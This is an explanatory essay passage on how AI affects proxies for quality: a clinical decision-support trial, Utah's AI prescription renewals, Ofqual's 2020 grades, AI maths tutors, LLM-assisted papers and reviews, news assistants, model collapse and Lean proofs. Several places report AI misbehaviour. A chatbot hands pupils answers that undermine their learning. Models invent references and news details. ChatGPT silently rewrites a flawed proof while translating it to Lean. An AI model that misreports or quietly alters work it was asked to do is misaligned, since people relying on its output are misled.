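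Penda's new tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the clinician's notes at key points in a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible danger to the patient. The clinician then had to look at the explanation before continuing, but could still disagree. The designers wanted to avoid alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings that appear too often.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits from the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A 16% reduction would mean, for example, 21 diagnostic errors in 100 visits instead of 25.

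This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because the study involved real patients and compared their care with what they would otherwise have received. But the raters judged the visits from the clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve ratings more than it improves care. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better, though most people recover from common illnesses anyway, so a benefit would be hard to detect. OpenAI staff helped write the study, and the company had an obvious interest in a good result.

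Giving a model to a professional does not always help. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. Penda had tried an earlier version of its tool and worked with its clinicians to increase use, which may account for part of the difference. Unlike Bean's participants, Penda's clinicians had also questioned and examined the patient before the model received any information, and they had the training to judge the model's objections.

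### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further and let a program make a medical decision without a clinician. Under a twelve-month agreement that the state signed in October 2025 and announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease. Medical Economics (2026) reports that no doctor had to approve the renewals. The program decides based on the patient's answers to its questions. It may renew an existing prescription but not start a new one, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles.

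The case for the trial is that people who run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a busy clinic to reply can come to harm, and most renewals are routine. But the purpose of requiring a renewal is to catch the few patients for whom the drug is no longer suitable, perhaps because their kidneys have got worse or another doctor has prescribed something that interacts with it. A program that relies on patients' answers will miss such a change if the patient does not know about it or does not think to mention it, as often happened in Bean's study.

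According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic says its system agrees with doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. St George's had relied on the same kind of evidence for its admissions program. Even if doctors are always right, a figure like this would prove little about renewals, because few need to be stopped. If doctors would stop ten of 1,000 requests, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 99% of the time. A useful trial would measure how many of those ten the program stops.

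In May 2026 the state considered requiring the program to consult patients' existing medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of having the records against the information doctors nationwide ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This standard is fair because a doctor who approves 40 renewals at the end of the day without opening a file may know less than a program that has just asked the patient ten questions. But the doctor can open the file when something looks odd, so the comparison should include unusual cases as well as typical ones.

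A doctor who renews a drug carelessly can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice, but a program has no licence to lose. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering its AI, and that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the pharmacist who fills the prescription may be the first professional to look at it. Insurance can compensate a patient injured by a wrong renewal, but only if someone notices the error, and a patient who feels unwell may blame the illness.

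## Education: the 2020 exam grades and AI tutors

In August 2020, pupils in England received A-level grades for exams they had not taken. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had designed the calculation, which relied heavily on each school's past results, and it withdrew the grades four days later. In a 2023 experiment in Turkey, pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems than their classmates but did worse when they had to work without it. Both cases involve measures that schools had good reason to trust, since a school's past results are usually a fair guide to its next ones and a correct exercise is usually a sign that the pupil has learned something.

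### Cancelled exams and optimistic teachers

A levels are the main exams for 18-year-olds in England who hope to go to university. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. According to Ofqual's summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), ministers wanted each pupil to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, and national results to follow a similar pattern to other years.

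Ofqual asked teachers to submit a grade for every pupil in every subject and a ranking of the pupils. It expected the rankings to be more reliable, because people are better at judging which of two pupils is stronger than at predicting a grade.

If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day.

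Even careful teachers could have produced such a rise. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B. An A is the most likely grade for each pupil, so their teacher submits ten As. In a real exam about three would have got a B, but nobody can know in advance which three. Giving each pupil the most likely grade would therefore have pushed the national results up. Ofqual chose to keep the national results steady, which meant lowering some pupils' grades without evidence from their own work.

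### How the calculation worked

Ofqual's full report sets out nine steps. For A levels in schools with reasonably large classes, they amount to this:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the past three years, and work out the share of pupils who achieved each grade or better. Call this c.
2. Divide pupils nationally into tenths by their results in GCSEs, the exams they took at 16, and work out how often pupils in each tenth went on to get each A-level grade.
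3. Use these national figures to predict the results of the school's past pupils (p) and of its current pupils (q).
4. Adjust the past results for the difference between the two groups: prediction = c + r × (q − p). The number r is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, in the past or current group, whichever is lower.
5. Hand out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
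6. Place all pupils in the country on a single scale and move the grade boundaries to bring the national totals close to their predicted level.

This calculation did not use the teachers' grades. Ofqual used the teachers' ranking of students to decide who got which grade, but the school's past results largely determined which grades were available.

Maya is an invented pupil in a chemistry class of 20. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally, and her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*. In the past three years, 60 pupils at her school took chemistry and none got an A*. This year's class is like the earlier ones, except that Maya replaces a pupil whose GCSE results were in the fifth tenth.

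In an example that Ofqual published, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. Exchanging one pupil in 20 therefore raises the prediction for A* by (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or about 1.8 percentage points. If everyone has a GCSE record, r is 1, and the class gets these grades:

| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better | Adjustment | Prediction for this year | Pupils with this grade or better | Places in the ranking that get this grade |
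|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 | None |
| A | 5% | +3.6 | 8.6% | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 25% | +3.4 | 28.4% | 6 | 3–6 |
| C | 60% | +2.0 | 62.0% | 12 | 7–12 |
| D | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 17 | 13–17 |
| E | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 19 | 18–19 |
| Fail | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The predicted 1.8% of a class of 20 is about a third of a pupil, which rounds down to none, so Maya gets an A. She has about 589 points on the national scale, where an A* starts at 600, so she could still get one if the last step lowered the national boundary by about 11 points.

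Maya's excellent GCSEs count for only a twentieth of the class's record. If another pupil from the top tenth had replaced one from the fifth, the prediction for A* would have been 3.6%, or 0.7 of a pupil, which rounds up to one. Maya would then have got the A*, although nothing about her had changed. The pupil ranked last fails because 5% of earlier pupils failed, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass.

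### Who kept their teachers' grades

Teachers had submitted 718,276 A-level grades. The calculation lowered 39.1% of them, or about 281,000, usually by one grade. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged.

Ofqual treated small classes differently, because a handful of past results says little about the next few pupils. It combined the size of the current class with the number of past pupils:

effective size = 1 ÷ (0.5/current pupils + 0.5/past pupils)

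If the result was below 5, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the statistics. Between 5 and 15, it combined them. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils had an effective size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% of the prediction and the statistics for 70%. Maya's class had an effective size of 30, so only the statistics counted. In a class of three with nine past pupils, the effective size would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

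This was a sensible response to limited evidence, but it left teachers' optimistic grades in place in some subjects and not in others. About 70% of the schools and colleges offering German had classes small enough to keep all their teachers' grades, compared with 9% of those offering maths. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points in German and by 0.8 points in maths. Among pupils who took both maths and further maths, a more advanced course with smaller classes, the share who did better in further maths rose from 0.2% to 3.1%.

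The rule also seems to have favoured private schools. The proportion of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, from 43.9% to 48.6%, while the proportion at sixth-form and further education colleges rose by only 0.3 points, from 20.5% to 20.8%. The formula did not depend on who ran a school, so small classes are the most likely explanation. Ofqual pointed out that such changes vary between types of school every year, and it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group.

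### Steady standards and individual pupils

Ofqual had good reasons for keeping national standards steady. Universities and employers compare applicants from different years, so a sudden rise in grades would have made an A from 2020 worth less than an A from 2019. Grades also needed to be fair within the year, but Ofqual had no time to train teachers in a common standard, and some schools had graded much more generously than others. Without an adjustment, a pupil with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to an equally good pupil with a lenient one.

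But national totals can be right while many individual grades are wrong. If earlier pupils' results at their schools lower Maya's grade from an A* to an A and raise a weaker pupil's from an A to an A*, the totals stay the same.

Ofqual tested how accurately its method predicted individual pupils' grades, using results from 2019. Excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject, the method was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable with the consistency of ordinary marking. However, Ofqual assumed in the test that the teachers' rankings were correct. An error of one grade can also decide whether a university accepts an applicant.

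The comparison with marking also ignores who suffers from the errors. An examiner can misjudge anybody's paper, and the pupil can ask for another examiner to read it. Ofqual's method predictably misjudged exceptional pupils at schools with weak records, and they had no exam paper to be re-marked. Predicting the school's results more accurately would not have helped Maya, so Ofqual had set out to predict the wrong thing.

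People had noticed this before results day. A letter in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of emails released under freedom of information law, warned that pupils would be judged on their school's record rather than individual merit. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2020), the minister Baroness Berridge said the problem of "outliers", strong pupils at schools that had not done well before, had come up during Ofqual's consultation. The plan was to correct their grades on appeal. This made sense if there were few outliers, but it left schools to find and correct the errors after universities had begun to act on the grades.

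### The withdrawal

On 17 August, Ofqual's chair announced that pupils would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). He apologised for the anguish the grades had caused and admitted that expecting schools to appeal had burdened teachers. In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the government attributed the change to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes".

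The decision gave pupils like Maya the grades their teachers had predicted, but it again put pupils with strict teachers at a disadvantage, which was the problem Ofqual had tried to solve. Taylor told a House of Commons committee in September that the affair had also disrupted universities and the following year's candidates. He said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept such a scheme.

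In FE Week's *The interview* (2021), Taylor called the task "an unsolvable problem", because the grades had to be accurate, avoid inflation and be acceptable to the public. He was probably right that no formula could have met all three requirements without exams, and that is a reason to decide openly which one to give up. Ministers had asked for grades broadly in line with earlier years, and many pupils found out how this affected them only when they opened their results.

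Statisticians wrote every formula in Ofqual's procedure, so it was not machine learning, but it had the same kind of fault as the other cases. People wanted a fair grade for each pupil, but they gave the calculation a target for each school. Like the admissions program at St George's, it reproduced past patterns, in this case across the whole country.

### Better practice, worse tests

AI tutors are supposed to help pupils learn, but learning is harder to measure than whether pupils finish an exercise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both in an experiment they described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

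Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in a study in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that they came from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute maths sessions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with a GPT-4 chat program similar to ChatGPT. Another used a version built with input from teachers, which gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional materials such as their textbook. Afterwards, all the pupils took a test without AI.

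KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils with no AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than those with no AI and did no better or worse on the test.

The table shows what these percentages would mean if pupils without AI had solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 out of 100 on the test. Those two starting figures are invented:

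| | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 59 | 50 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 91 | 60 |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think the pupils without AI were the weakest, although they did at least as well as the others on the test.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". For example, pupils usually solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by looking for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5, which they will also have to do in the test. A pupil who copies x = 2 and x = 3 from a chatbot has the right answer but has not practised finding those numbers.

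The same example may explain why hints raised practice scores so much without improving test results. A hint such as "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5?" leaves the pupil to find the numbers but gives away the method. Pupils get no such hint in the test. They may have become good at following hints, which is only part of solving an equation.

Practice scores used to be a better proxy for learning because a pupil working alone could raise them mainly by learning. With a chatbot, pupils can raise them much more easily without learning. This is another example of Goodhart's law, although pupils in Turkey didn't need a bonus for correct exercises, since most people given a worksheet want to finish it.

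The ordinary chatbot was aligned in the narrow sense that it gave pupils the answers they asked for, but it did not serve their longer-term interest in learning maths. The pupils may have wanted to learn, as their teachers wanted them to, but they did not say so in the chat. Training on human approval could make this worse, because a pupil in a hurry will probably rate a full solution above a hint.

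This experiment was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that easy answers reduced learning in these lessons. But it covered one school, one subject and a few sessions with a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, which could make their explanations more useful but give pupils less reason to check them.

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review, also warns that general chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking and that relying on them can weaken memory. Microsoft sells AI products, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the harm. FutureEd describes "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, worries that the "cognitive surrender" seen with maths word problems may also be happening in writing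 and science.

Teachers can make a similar mistake with their own work. The draft study "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", which FutureEd also reports, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey in 2025. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish studies, thinks some teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results were not good enough. A complete lesson plan or worksheet is normally a sign that the teacher has thought about the lesson or that the pupil has practised.

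### Trials in which pupils gained

Three other trials found that AI tutors could match or beat the alternative. The newest, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026), tested a tutor called Medly in English secondary schools. For four weeks, pupils aged about 13 to 15 spent around half an hour a week revising a science topic they had already studied. A computer randomly assigned each pupil to use Medly or revise in their own way.

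Medly asks pupils to write out answers to exam-style questions, marks them by the exam boards' criteria and adjusts the difficulty. On a later test with different questions, its users averaged 13.95 marks out of 35, compared with 11.39 for the other group, after adjustment for pre-trial scores. The difference is a third of a standard deviation, which means the average Medly user would have beaten about 63% of the other group if the scores followed a bell curve. The researchers found no clear sign that poorer pupils gained more or less than others.

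The main weakness is that 285 of the 929 pupils never took the final test. The dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%), and nobody knows how the missing pupils would have scored. The test also resembled what Medly trains pupils to do, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions. Harrison and colleagues call their findings preliminary and want schools to repeat such short trials, because an AI product can change substantially before a longer study is finished.

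*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help through online chat. Some chatted with human tutors alone. For others, a Google model trained for teaching drafted the messages and human tutors supervised it. Pupils helped by the model then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. Because the trial was small, it is stronger evidence that the model did no worse than human tutors than that it did better. It also does not show how the model would perform unsupervised, and Google had an interest in the outcome.

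Harrison and colleagues also cite an experiment in undergraduate physics at Harvard, published in 2025 by Gregory Kestin and colleagues. The 194 students learned one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and group problems. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. The designers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal only one step at a time.

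### Why the results differ

The four trials asked different questions, as the table shows:

| Trial | What the AI did | What the others did | Result without the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answered whatever pupils asked | Practised with traditional materials | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | Gave hints prepared with teachers | Practised with traditional materials | No difference |
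| Harrison and colleagues | Set questions and marked written answers | Revised in their own way | 2.6 marks out of 35 higher |
| LearnLM Team | Drafted messages for human tutors to supervise | Chatted with human tutors | 5.5 percentage points higher |
| Kestin and colleagues | Explained new material step by step | Attended an interactive class | Higher |

The most important difference is probably what the pupil has to do before getting help. Medly's pupils had to write an answer before they could get it marked, whereas a user of the ordinary chatbot could ask for the solution straight away. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence for this, because it compared two versions built on the same model and only the one that gave answers freely lowered test scores.

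The choice of comparison group may also explain why Medly helped while the Turkish hint version did not. The Turkish pupils without AI spent their sessions solving problems, which is already a good way to learn maths. Some of the English pupils who revised in their own way may have spent the half hour rereading notes. A tutor with the same effect on pupils can look more useful when compared with weak revision than with well-organised practice.

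The students also differed. Harvard undergraduates have shown they can study without being made to, and a 14-year-old may be more tempted to skip the work. The few teachers who completed Harrison's survey said pupils varied in how willing they were to reason through a question instead of looking for an immediate answer. Medly users who answered more questions did better on the test, but keen pupils would probably have done better anyway, so this does not prove that making everyone answer more would help.

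No trial varied each of these features separately, so the explanations remain tentative. They all imply that a developer cannot judge a tutor by how many exercises its users complete.

### What pupils do and what schools require

Most pupils do not use a tutor that researchers designed for a trial. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the 2023 share, and that by late 2025 about 64% used AI chatbots for some purpose. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. These figures do not distinguish between asking for an explanation and asking for an answer. According to FutureEd, the AI company Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

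England's Department for Education lets schools decide how to use AI, within the law on child safety and data protection. China's education ministry issued guidelines in 2025 that bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI tools on their own. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will regulate systems that mark pupils' work.

The rules are stricter for assessed work. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main British exam boards, requires pupils to submit their own work and acknowledge any use of AI. Teachers must not accept work they suspect is not the pupil's own.

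Such rules protect grades more than learning. The Turkish pupils did not cheat, because the researchers had given them the chatbot and the practice did not count towards a qualification. A pupil revising at home with a chatbot can lose the same benefit of practice without breaking any rule. Teachers can check for this by occasionally setting similar problems in class without a chatbot. If a pupil who gets every homework question right cannot solve them, the teacher still has time to help before the exam.

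## Knowledge production: papers, peer review and machine-made answers

People want the findings in research and reference works to be true and checked by somebody, and they want research findings to be new as well. Universities, publishers and software companies can't easily measure these qualities, so they count accepted papers, citations and satisfied users instead. Readers with little time may likewise trust an article because it is fluent and has a long list of references. These were reasonable proxies when only somebody who knew the subject could produce such an article, but a language model can now produce one in a minute.

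### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a set of six language models for scientific work. Its makers' ambition was "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks" (quoted in Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, 2025). According to Silicon Republic, Meta said the model could write papers and encyclopedia articles with references and formulas.

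Anyone could try Meta's Galactica model online, and some scientists who tried it complained that its articles looked real but were "pseudo-science". Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Galactica was trained to continue scientific text, and a false claim in the right style can fit that objective about as well as a true one. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that Meta paused the demo after three days but still let researchers request access to the models.

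Many of Galactica's first users knew enough science to test it, which helps explain why they found its faults so quickly. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references. OpenAI kept it online, and scientists soon began using it to write.

### How much of the literature do models help to write?

Few authors say how much they used a language model, so researchers estimate it from vocabulary. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delves" suddenly became much more common in biomedical abstracts. Suppose a word appeared in 1% of abstracts every year until 2022, and in 6% in 2024. Unless something else made the word popular, a model wrote or edited at least 5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word.

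Dmitry Kobak and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than 15 million abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). In the version published in 2025, they estimated that models had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak examined the full text of open-access biomedical papers and found an excess of such words in 89% of them by the end of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a full paper has many more places than an abstract where traces of a model can appear. Some scientists may also have picked up the words from reading each other's work.

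Neither figure measures how many papers are wrong. Both include researchers who ask a model to correct their English as well as those who let it invent a discussion section. Holzwarth and colleagues count the removal of language barriers as a benefit, and it is a large one for scientists who used to pay for language editing or see reviewers reject good work for its grammar. But journal editors can no longer take clear prose as a sign that the author understood the subject.

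### Invented references

Language models invent references for the same reasons that they invent court decisions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, ran the scan, had people verify the results, and found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each paper had gone to three to five expert reviewers, so between 159 and 265 reviews had failed to stop the invented citations.

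Papers in language technology and computing education also cite works that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one such reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 such references in 14 papers, but the number of references at the field's main symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

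An invented reference proves that nobody checked the entry, but not that the paper's results are false. In one example from *Testing Our Foundations*, the title and the conference were real but every author was wrong, which could happen if somebody read the right paper and let a model format the bibliography. Conference reviewers are usually unpaid and gain nothing by looking up 60 references, so the problem passes to whoever later searches for the missing work or relies on the claim it was supposed to support.

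### Who writes the reviews?

Reviewers use language models too. The AI-detection company Pangram examined the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. It estimated that people wrote 43% of the reviews without AI help and that AI generated 21% in full, according to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026).

These percentages depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran Pangram's method and a new one on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference:

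| How the detector classed the review | Pangram's method | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated it | 24% | 5% |
| A person wrote it and AI refined it | 32% | 61% |
| A person wrote it alone | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how AI was actually used in these reviews, so we cannot tell from the comparison which method is better. Both methods imply that AI had some part in more than half of the reviews. Their results differ on the more important question of how often reviewers left the judgment to AI as well as the wording.

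Human peer review is a low standard to compare AI models against. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A model that reads every line might well catch mistakes that a tired reviewer misses. But human committees at least make different mistakes from one another. If thousands of reviewers consult the same few models, authors can find out what those models rate highly and write to match.

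### More papers on fewer topics

A scientist's career depends largely on publications and citations, and AI seems to help with both. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and covered all kinds of AI, including older machine-learning methods for analysing data. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered 4.6% fewer topics, and the scientists who did it engaged with one another's work 22% less.

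The comparison of careers cannot show that AI caused the whole difference, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories probably adopt new tools sooner. A plausible reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Suppose ten laboratories can each study either a protein with a huge public database or a soil fungus that hardly anyone has measured. Each will publish faster by choosing the protein, so nobody studies the fungus. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tools appear to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

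None of the laboratories in this example has done anything wrong, and their AIs have served them well. The harm falls on people who might have needed to know about the fungus. It resembles the harm from Großmann's flood of individually reasonable comments to a government agency, but is much harder to notice because missed discoveries leave no record.

### Answers to questions about the news

Most people learn new facts from the news, and increasingly from chatbots' versions of it. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated the project, which the BBC had begun with an earlier study, and described it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

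Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, which the BBC/EBU toolkit for developers defines as one that could materially mislead the user. According to the EBU, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and out-of-date information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of problems with its sources. Results had improved since the BBC's earlier study.

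The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were false. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for an audience, and they did not give the same questions to people using a search engine. Newer assistants may do better. Bad sourcing still matters when an answer is right, because a link is the easiest way for the user to check it. Without one, a user who doubts the answer has to search again, and most people who are satisfied with a confident and agreeable reply will not bother.

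In 2025, 7% of people who got news online used AI assistants for it, rising to 15% among those under 25. News publishers are also losing readers. The BBC/EBU report cites the *Financial Times*, which said 25–30% fewer readers were reaching it through search. If readers stop visiting the organisations that pay reporters, the assistants will have fewer reliable news stories to summarise.

### When errors return as training data

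Developers train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes the output of older models. Suppose two countries signed an obscure treaty in 1714, and only three web pages mention the date. A chatbot swaps two digits and gives 1741, and four people paste its answer into web articles. The next model's training data then contains 1741 on four pages out of seven, so the model is likely to repeat the error. A careful reader who compares sources may also decide that 1741 is right.

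Rare facts can also disappear. Suppose one text in 100 describes an unusual form of a disease. A model trained on these texts writes 100 new ones, each with a 1% chance of mentioning the unusual form. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Another model trained only on the new texts could not recover what they left out.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on the output of its previous version. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Their 2024 paper in *Nature* called this deterioration "model collapse".

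Their experiment replaced most or all of the human writing at each step, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that it helps a great deal to keep the old data and add the new. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error that comes from noise grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate instead, the error is at most

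1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times the original, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow.

Keeping the old data would save the rare disease from disappearing, but it would not remove the wrong date from the four articles. For that, somebody has to check the new text before training on it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, also in 2024, found that selecting good examples from a model's output can prevent collapse, even with an imperfect checker. Whether developers can do this depends on the subject, because the cost of checking varies enormously:

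| Claim | Who or what can check it | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| A cited work exists | Software with a good database | Seconds |
| A formal proof is valid | A proof-checking program | Usually minutes |
| A chatbot reported a news story correctly | A journalist | Minutes to hours |
| A paper answers an open research question | Specialists in the subject | Days |
| A drug is safe and works | Doctors and patients in a trial | Years |

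### What a proof checker guarantees

Results in mathematics are easier to check reliably than those in any other science. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A computer then checks whether every step follows from the definitions and the accepted rules of logic. If the proof uses no extra assumptions and skips no steps, the theorem follows, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

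This guarantee covers only the theorem as somebody typed it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If somebody entered a definition of "prime" that mistakenly included every odd number, the conjecture would be easy to prove, since any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both of those are odd. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid but wouldn't prove the conjecture for actual primes. A person has to check that the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean.

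The proof that people read may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem states that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, based on the claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, but p(0) is 1. ChatGPT was supposed to translate this argument into Lean. It silently replaced it with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true all along, but anyone who took the Lean check as evidence for the written proof would have been wrong.

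On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the proof don't match. One estimate in the paper needs only four extra derivatives of a function to control a certain quantity, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, because nobody has checked that estimate by computer.

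Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had instead found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, had not known of these solutions. The announcement was embarrassing, but the search was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao saw this kind of help with the literature as AI's most immediate contribution at the time.

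### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of new results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

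About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, pointed out four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 58%, readers depended on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

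Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

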